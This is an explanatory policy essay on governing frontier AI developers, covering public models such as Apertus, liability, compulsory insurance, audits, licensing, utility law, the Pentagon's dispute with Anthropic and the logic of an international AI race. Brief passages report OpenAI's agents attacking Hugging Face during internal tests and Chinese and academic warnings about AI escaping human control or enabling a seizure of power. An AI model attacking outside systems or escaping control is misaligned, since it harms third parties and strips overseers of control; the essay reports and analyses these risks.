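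Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, or weights. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in more than 1,000 languages, around 40% of it not in English. They left out pages from websites that had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if the pages were collected before the request. Schneier on Security calls the data "appropriately licensed", which overstates it, since a site that never objected has not given permission. The training ran on Alps, a public supercomputer that Switzerland already had. The developers published the training code and data preparation methods along with the weights, so outsiders can check how they made the model, which no frontier developer allows.

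Apertus is a small model by current standards. Training the larger version took an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the common rule of thumb of multiplying parameters by training tokens and then by six. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about three times as much computation for GPT-4, released in 2023. Renting the chips for a run like Apertus's would cost about $20 million. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and its own use of its models in the first half of 2026.

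On standard tests, the larger Apertus scored about as well as a Meta model of the same size from July 2024, so it was more than a year behind when it appeared. Schneier on Security acknowledges that it "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models, but describes it as far ahead of them on transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright.

### Why open models might need public money

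A government might pay for an open model even though companies give them away, because a company releases weights only for as long as that helps its business. The company chooses the data, the languages and the licence, and it can keep the next version to itself. Users can adapt the released model, but they have no say in the next one and still have to find the chips to run it. Supporters of public AI want public money for the whole chain of data, computing and staff. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) asks for affordable access for everyone and for public accountability over how developers build the models. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (2026) argues that domestic companies do not solve the problem, because they are for-profit too.

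The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, responding to the American proposal *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argues that the public sector cannot build its own version of what the industry has done. Open-source software is already a partnership between companies, governments and universities, he says, and governments cannot solve their shortage of skilled people simply by spending more. The Swiss project partly answers this objection, since it found skilled people in the country's universities. But it built a model that was good for 2024, which supports his argument. A public developer that wanted to reach the frontier would need a budget hundreds of times larger than the Swiss project's, and would then face many of the same deadlines as its private rivals.

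### Can a trailing model change the leaders?

Schneier on Security's June essay proposes an "AI public option", a public model good enough that private ones must match or beat it to win business. This could work well for things buyers can compare, such as price, privacy and advertising. A school that can get a decent free model without ads has little reason to accept one with ads.

Public ownership could make private developers rush even more. If a private model earns $1 billion a month until a free one catches up, a one-year lead is worth $12 billion, and three more months of safety testing would cost a quarter of that. With a six-month lead, the same testing would cost half of the $6 billion. A private developer therefore depends more on its newest release as free models improve. The loss is smaller if free models learn from private ones, because the delay then holds them back too. Apertus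 is too far behind to have this effect, but Chinese open-weight models probably have it already. Schneier and Nathan Sanders noted in August that the Chinese models trail the leading labs by only a few months, and that a new model has very little time to earn back its cost.

A public developer can influence private ones without taking their customers. Companies often say that a safeguard is impossible or too expensive, and officials who have never trained a model find it hard to contradict them. The Swiss team removed the text of every site that had opted out and still matched a commercial model of the same size, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it cannot do the same. People who have trained a large model could also staff a regulator or an outside evaluator, or publish the safety research that private developers underfund. None of this requires a public model to be the best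 in the world, though research on the dangers of the most capable systems would still require access to them.

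## Can law make safety pay whoever owns the company?

A regulator whose staff had trained large models would still need rules to enforce, and the columnist Robert Armstrong thinks rules matter far more than companies' promises. In *AI companies are just companies* (Financial Times, April 2026), he predicted that AI companies would maximise shareholders' returns up to the legal limit, and that when profit conflicts with their principles, "profit will win every time". Armstrong accepts that Dario Amodei sincerely worries about AI's dangers, but thinks this makes no difference, because investors would sack an overcautious chief executive and companies pay for harm to outsiders only when someone forces them to.

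Much of the evidence on purpose and ownership supports Armstrong. Companies that signed the Business Roundtable's pledge made almost no changes to their own documents, and in the two-lab example a lab that cares about outsiders loses income to one that doesn't. A rule that binds both labs prevents that loss, and it works whether the owners are founders, a foundation or a pension fund.

Armstrong is wrong about Amodei's job, at least since Anthropic's listing, because outside shareholders cannot remove him. He also says little about where the rules come from. The journalist Rebecca Kern explained in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape AI laws in New York and Illinois before the legislatures passed them. If companies help set legal limits, their leaders' intentions affect how strict those limits are.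 Leaders also decide how to comply, for example whether to report an accident at once or argue that it falls outside the law's definition.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens. In the two-lab example, if a court made a Fast lab pay for all the harm it did, going Fast would leave it 20 worse off, so it would choose Careful even if its owners cared only about money. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* predicts that developers would work hard to stop their models from helping criminals or recommending scams if they had to pay for the results.

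This works when a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford the damages. Suppose instead that a company worth $1 trillion wants to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the owners cannot lose more than their company, so their expected loss is $10 billion. The other $40 billion falls on victims and taxpayers. Even a perfect court would make these owners count only a fifth of the harm, a weight of 0.2. In the simplest version of the two-lab example, a lab is careful only if that weight is above 0.6.

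Suppose extra security work costing $15 billion would halve the risk. The work is worth $25 billion to the public but only $5 billion to the owners, so they skip it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay what a court would order.

Liability may encourage caution even less than this suggests. If the disaster would ruin the company anyway, the owners would lose their trillion with or without a lawsuit, so the threat of one gives them no further reason to be careful. That threat is weakest for a new company trying to catch up, because a small developer has less to lose than a large one.

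The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If the company in the example expected a 10% chance of such a near miss and a $500 billion award after it, its expected liability would be the full $50 billion. A judge is unlikely to award $500 billion for an accident that did little damage, but much smaller awards would still help.

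Victims often also have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts look partly at what others in the industry do. If every developer skips a test, skipping it looks reasonable. Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, suggests that September's voluntary accord could change that standard. A signatory that neglected the internal controls and outside audit it had promised could find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

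### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a company pay for risk in advance. A developer worth $20 billion might have a model with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Without insurance, the owners' expected loss is $200 million a year. If the law requires $100 billion of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $1 billion a year. A precaution that halves the risk is then worth about $500 million a year to the developer, instead of $100 million.

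Insurance also tempts a company to be careless, because the company has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asks when insurers prevent more harm than this temptation causes. Insurers can charge risky customers more, leave them to bear part of each loss, monitor them and refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only on paper or to hide information.

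Trout expects insurance to do most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer, because market pressure already discourages many everyday accidents. He would set these conditions for frontier AI:

- The law requires cover for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, and leaves routine ones alone.
- One specialist insurer covers the few major developers, so no competitor can undercut it.
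- The insurer is ideally a mutual, which its customers own.
- Developers may not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer of their own.

He also thinks insurance works best when victims do not have to prove fault, or when the law makes one party responsible for all claims. He doubts such an insurer would appear unless the law required developers to buy cover.

With a mutual insurer, all developers would pay for a disaster at any one of them, so each would have a reason to want the insurer to be strict with everyone. But the developers would also own the insurer that inspects them, and they might prefer it to be lenient with everyone.

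No insurer could pay out $5 trillion. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and together these provide about $16 billion to compensate victims. A premium reflects only the damage that the policy covers, so for the worst risks an insurer's power to refuse cover matters more than its prices. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, so their estimates could be badly wrong. But an insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, whereas a founder who does so may gain from it for years. Trout lists founders' overconfidence among the problems that insurance could correct.

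### Audits

Insurers, courts and investors need to know what happens inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants check a company's books. At present, careful and careless developers can publish similar safety statements, and buyers cannot tell which developers are careful. If auditors can, careful developers may win contracts, attract investors or pay lower insurance premiums.

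How much an audit reveals depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next, auditors get more internal information and examine the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice.

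They would also make audit findings expire when the company changes its models, because a conclusion can go out of date within days. To stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor, they want standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor. A public body would supervise the auditors, as one has supervised American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Some of the paper's contributors belong to organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably get more work from the plan.

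An audit changes a developer's incentives only if someone acts on it, and customers have little reason to act on dangers to other people. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits of the AI companies they buy from, especially in defence and health.

### Licences and waiting periods

A licensing system keeps a model off the market until a regulator approves it. If neither lab in the two-lab example could sell a model without passing the regulator's tests, neither would gain by skipping them. Waiting periods like the one in Amodei's November plan also shrink the reward for going first. Both measures apply before any harm occurs, so they do not depend on how much the company could pay afterwards. They would also restrain a publicly owned lab, whereas a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another.

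A developer could still cheat, for instance by secretly using a model before its waiting period ends. If the regulator catches half of all cheats, the fine must exceed 60 to deter a developer who would gain 30 by cheating. In the harder version of the example, where speed also brings in new money, the gain is 70 and the fine must exceed 140. The cheating lab earns only 120 and could not pay that, so the regulator would also need the power to stop the lab.

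A licence that covered only public release would also miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, before a regulator would have had a finished product to approve.

### AI as a public utility

Sam Altman has said he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes how American lawmakers applied public utility law to power, water, railways, airlines, pipelines, telephones and banks, and at times to grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. These businesses mostly supplied services that other activities depended on, and competition among them worked poorly, often because a few companies could serve everyone most cheaply or because customers found it hard to switch.

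According to Sitaraman, the law aimed to build infrastructure at scale, keep it reliable and prevent ruinous competition. It also limited monopoly prices and favouritism, and it widened access. Its tools varied by industry. In its brief on AI, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) recommends separating businesses that should not have the same owner, and requiring companies to treat similar customers alike and make their systems work with competitors'. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think such rules, set in advance, will probably work better than competition lawsuits brought after the damage is done.

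*Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) divides AI into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The cloud looks like the best fit for utility regulation because, according to the paper, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two thirds of the market. All three also have a stake in the success of particular AI models. An equal-treatment rule could stop a cloud company from giving its favoured developer cheaper or faster computing than others.

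The market for models is also concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collect nearly 90% of what businesses pay to connect their software to AI models, according to figures cited in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want to bar the three from using price, speed or quality to hold back competitors. Such a rule would help a business like Spellbook, whose contract-review software competes with a product Anthropic sells. Applications resemble a utility least because they have many suppliers.

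These measures deal with price and access and do little to prevent catastrophe. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) starts from OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats, and concludes that the state should regulate AI as a utility. But giving every customer the same price and speed does not make the model safer. It need not increase the danger either, since a developer with a duty to treat similar customers alike could still turn away someone asking for a toxin.

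Utility law could even speed up AI development. Sitaraman emphasises that it was partly meant to make industries grow faster. Regulators have often let utilities earn a fixed return on their capital, which rewards them for building more. The sales of American reactors also provide no evidence that utilities ran safer plants than companies selling power at market prices.

The old aim of preventing ruinous competition is the most relevant to a race between AI developers. If a regulator capped their profits, each would gain less by taking customers from the others. But like the profit-sharing described earlier, the cap would influence only labs that already cared about outsiders.

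The National AI Charter Act, a proposal in Congress outlined by Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would combine utility rules with safety rules. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. Officials would test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns, according to Broadband Breakfast. The ban on owning both would mainly protect competition, while the tests and shutdowns would address catastrophic risk.

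### What the law requires in late 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The main written duties on frontier developers come from the European Union and three American states.

| Law | Main duties on frontier developers | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
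| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report incidents and protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclose safety practices and report incidents, under a new state oversight office | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's law | Undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance with the state's safeguards | From 2028 |

California's law allows fines on developers of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, the maximum is currently less than $150 million, but from January it will be more than $1 billion because the company's revenue has grown so much in 2026.

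Beyond these fines, a company that breaks its published safety promises risks a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. In October it confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic as well, CBS News reported. The risk of a case gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also encourage them to promise less. Laws like California's make it harder for them to say nothing, because they require a published plan.

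The strongest federal control has come without a statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells the national security agencies to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a framework under which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies (Reddy 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government can then have access to the model for up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

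Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

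The libertarian Cato Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress both object to this system. Unlike with the licences in the two-lab example, developers do not know what they must do to pass, because the administration has not published the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers complained about being left out when the administration met the largest AI companies in August. Emil Michael, a senior member of the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

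When rules are secret, companies benefit from staying on good terms with officials, and making a safer model may not help them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June order had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model. The Center for American Progress allows that the action may have been legitimate. Officials explained so little that outsiders cannot settle the question. The uncertainty has even made some in the industry miss President Biden's regulations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

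Congress may replace this system with published rules after Democrats take control of both houses in January. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that federal officials could order developers to fix inadequate safeguards and states could keep stricter laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Democrats' majorities are too small to override a veto, so the bill would become law only if Trump accepted it or many Republicans voted to override him.

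### Cost, capture and expertise

The executive order says that the United States leads in AI because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Nottingham's *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* sets out a subtler version of this objection, that developers cannot afford heavy liability because most of the value they create goes to other people. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion, give customers another $30 billion of benefits and cause $20 billion of expected harm. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $20 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it.

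A subsidy could fix this, and Nottingham notes that supporters of liability often want one. Most safety rules also delay a model rather than ban it, and customers lose little of their $30 billion by waiting two months. Developers can still lose a lot. In the harder version of the two-lab example, a rule that made both labs Careful would cost them 80 in profit and spare outsiders 100 in harm. If the harm were below 80, the rule would be a mistake, and regulators will seldom know the exact figure.

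Critics' charge of capture against Amodei's plan could also apply to the state laws. Kern expects the big developers to put up less resistance to a federal bill based on those laws because they helped shape them. Sitaraman mentions that some people see the whole history of utility law as capture, because regulated businesses often benefited, but he argues that a rule can help a business and the public at once. Illinois negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI and still became the first state to require independent audits. California's publication duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does not burden start-ups. A secret federal framework that only the largest companies have seen is much more clearly a concern, and publishing it would be an easy remedy. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release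 of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Governments may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models, since developers pay experts far more than a regulator can. Audits and insurance partly solve this because private experts do the detailed work. The regulator then has the easier job of checking that auditors are competent and independent and that insurers hold enough money to pay claims. But a government official still has to decide when a danger is serious enough to stop a company. An official who relies entirely on the company's own engineers for that decision will find it hard to refuse them.

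## Do governments that call AI a shared good act differently?

Governments can stop AI companies, but they may also want those companies' models for their own economies or armies, so they compete over AI as well as regulating it. The United States describes AI as a race, while China calls it a global public good. If seeing AI as a shared good changes what a state does, the two countries should behave differently.

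### Four governments and their records

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has *Winning the Race* in its title, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). But the administration has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and lets Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chip to China on certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that Washington has not always behaved as if it were racing. They also find that the administration has shown little concern for alignment. Since June 2026, however, the administration has had a framework for examining new models before release, though it keeps the rules secret and still calls AI a race.

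China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025, calls AI an international public good. That month Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese companies publish the weights of the strongest open models, but this is also a good way for companies behind the frontier to win users, so it does not prove that they or their government see AI as a shared good. Chinese regulators require developers to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, but the assessment deals largely with political content and social stability.

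China's official language about the dangers of AI has become much stronger. In November 2026, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, but these are still promises. In September, *Global Times* had dismissed Amodei's slowdown as a way to hold China back.

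European leaders talk mostly about technological sovereignty, or not depending on foreign technology. In Dublin in November, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. That is less than Anthropic alone must pay its suppliers over the next year. The centres would mainly serve European companies and researchers. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, she put the cost of the wider goal at €500 billion or more. Yet the EU is the only one of the four that imposes binding safety duties on frontier developers and backs them with large fines. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December, also makes software producers liable for harm without proof of fault.

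India has used the slogan "AI for All" since 2018. In 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44% was for computing, which the state offers cheaply to start-ups and universities. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that the government might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a developer it supports. The stake would give the public a claim on value that public computing helped create. The mission set aside 204.6 million rupees, or 0.2% of its budget, for "safe and trusted AI". India's 2025 guidelines on AI rely on existing laws and voluntary measures.

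| | How it describes AI | What it shares | What it withholds | Safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A race to win | Some advanced chips, even with China | Its best chips and the rules of its model tests | Checks before release, under secret rules |
| China | A public good for the world | Open weights, through its companies | Uncensored AI at home | Review before release, largely of content; frontier standards promised |
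| European Union | A matter of sovereignty | Public computing, mainly for Europeans | The same computing, from most outsiders | Binding duties on frontier developers |
| India | AI for all | Cheap computing, for Indian users | Little, since it has no frontier model | Voluntary guidelines and 0.2% of the mission's budget |

How a government describes AI is a poor guide to its safety measures. Of the four cases, Europe talks most about its own independence and has the strictest frontier rules, while India promises AI for all and spends almost nothing on safety. Four cases can't settle the question, especially because a country's position in the AI race affects both its language and its conduct. Europe has few frontier developers to protect, so it has less to lose from strict rules. India has less frontier risk of its own to control. China is some months behind the United States, and a country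 that is behind gains from persuading others to share. China's description of AI as a public good would be more credible if China took the lead and kept publishing its best models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Companies that limit how their AI is used can also be punished by their own government. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could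 not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. It still restricted surveillance, arguing that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and decisions to kill, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to make them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

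Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence work as a possible source of spying or sabotage. His threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

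Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Sam Altman said reflected similar principles on surveillance and weapons.

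Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The only official justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it defended. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a risk.

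The appeals court in Washington, D.C., had already refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing what the military needed, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Almost any contractor could be a risk if, as Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, the majority read the law to cover any control a supplier exercises over its product, whatever the motive, according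 to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the designation that Lin struck down has no effect unless a higher court revives it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

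Thayer (2026) makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that the military cannot plan around a crucial supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. Many people who distrust Hegseth would still not want a private company to decide how a democracy fights. These concerns justify buying from another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do, but they don't justify barring contractors from using Claude in their civilian business.

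In the two-lab example, a lab with no stake in its rival chooses Careful only if it gives outside harm a weight above 0.6. If the government takes 10 from any lab that is Careful, the advantage of going Fast rises from 30 to 40, and the weight must exceed 0.8. If the government takes 20, a lab will go Fast even if it counts outside harm as its own loss.

Anthropic could afford the punishment. The $200 million agreement was worth less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the company told the court that cancellations could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting it. A smaller developer that sold mainly to the government might not have survived. Because the "any lawful use" clause applies to every Pentagon AI contract, developers can no longer compete for those contracts by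 offering stricter limits.

### Must states race?

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Advocates of racing to build AGI argue similarly that if one country holds back, another will go ahead. Their argument assumes that AGI is achievable soon and that some rival is racing towards it or soon will be. It also assumes that a state with sole control of AGI could dominate all the others, so it matters enormously which state that is.

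Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as a prisoner's dilemma with invented numbers, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters. In the table, higher numbers are better for the state making the choice.

| | Neither races | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

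In the first row, a state does better by racing whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). But when both race, each gets 2, while each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a race between two states because racing makes several disasters more likely. AI might escape control, or whoever controls it might use it to seize power. A state that feared being left behind might start a war, perhaps a nuclear one if AI seemed able to find its submarines. Solving alignment would prevent only the first of these. Racing also makes alignment harder, because if development moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Safety tests that find a danger are of little use if the developer cannot stop without falling behind.

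A lead in AI may not bring domination, which lowers the value of racing alone. A single advance may not be decisive if a rival is only slightly behind, and the rival can stay close by stealing model weights or training on the leader's outputs. AI companies' security is not good enough to keep out a determined state.

Even with the revised numbers, a state never does worse by racing than by holding back. It does equally well if its rival holds back (3 either way) and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore also needs the claim that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does.

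Suppose the rival will race with probability a if a state holds back, and with a higher probability b if it races. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − a) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − b) + b, or 3 − 2b. Holding back is better when

b > 1.5a.

If there is a 40% chance that the rival will race even if the state holds back, holding back is better only if racing would raise that chance above 60%. If the chance is already more than two thirds, holding back cannot be the better choice on these numbers. But if a race between two states were worse than losing the race, for instance because it risked human extinction, holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this possibility seriously but do not decide whether it is true.

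Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that it does not yet appear to be, at least in public. They point out that much talk of a race comes from American technology companies, which gain from it, and compare these companies with earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats. A government could race in secret, and public statements are weak evidence about its plans. But if China is undecided, American talk of a race is among the things most likely to push it into one.

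Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a subtler case for racing in 2024, arguing that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the leading government would want to. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that at least one part of the American government would not.

### Three models for building AI together

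States could avoid racing by building the most advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, proposed another model, Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) has the most detailed plan of the three, a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies.

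| | Laboratory like CERN | Organisation like Intelsat | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would own the result? | Member states together, with published findings | Members, in proportion to their investment | The partnership, with the US government making the main decisions |
| Who could join? | States that existing members accept | In principle, any state that invests | Democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Google and Anthropic |
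| How would members catch cheating? | They see the laboratory's work, but not secret work at home | The same | Chip tracking, data centre audits and an international inspectorate |
| Would it provoke outsiders? | Less, if rivals could join | Yes, if one country dominated it | Yes, though shared test results might reassure them |

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one of them. Members pay according to national income and have one vote each. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little to steal and little reason to cheat. Belfield therefore thinks CERN is a poor model for AI, which has obvious military uses, and considers a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". Politics still affected CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia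 in 2024 over the war in Ukraine.

Intelsat is a closer match because satellites did matter strategically. The United States was well ahead in satellites when Intelsat began in 1964, but it needed foreign partners because a satellite link requires a ground station at each end. It gave other countries shares and votes in proportion to their use of the system and kept about 61% for itself. The partners resented this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's votes at 40%. Intelsat served countries all over the world and became a private company in 2001.

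The Soviet Union and its allies set up alternatives to both, with a physics institute at Dubna in 1956 and a satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. American restrictions also annoyed Intelsat's own members. France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, and the United States agreed to launch the satellite in 1974 only on condition that they did not use it commercially. That condition helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane.

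Belfield compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and its allies help pay for, getting access according to how much they contribute. The partnership would train its models in the United States under military-grade security, then offer access through a central service or give the weights to licensed bodies in each member country. The United States would consult its partners but probably not let them outvote it. Their real influence would come from threatening to leave, a threat with some force because the Dutch company ASML makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

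Belfield's plan relies on the same concentrated supply chain to catch cheats. Countries that wanted advanced chips would have to accept inspection. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for a secret training run. Later chips might be designed not to start a large run until all the parties had approved it. These checks would work less well as better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer or more ordinary chips, and Belfield accepts that the plan depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress.

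Belfield also argues that allies would help the United States afford training runs that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That reason has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic alone has signed commitments worth $895.4 billion. The stronger argument is that if the leading labs worked on one project, they would have no reason to take customers from each other, as with full cross-ownership in the two-lab example. But the rivalry with China would remain, and so would the motive to earn new money quickly, because Belfield wants companies to profit from the partnership.

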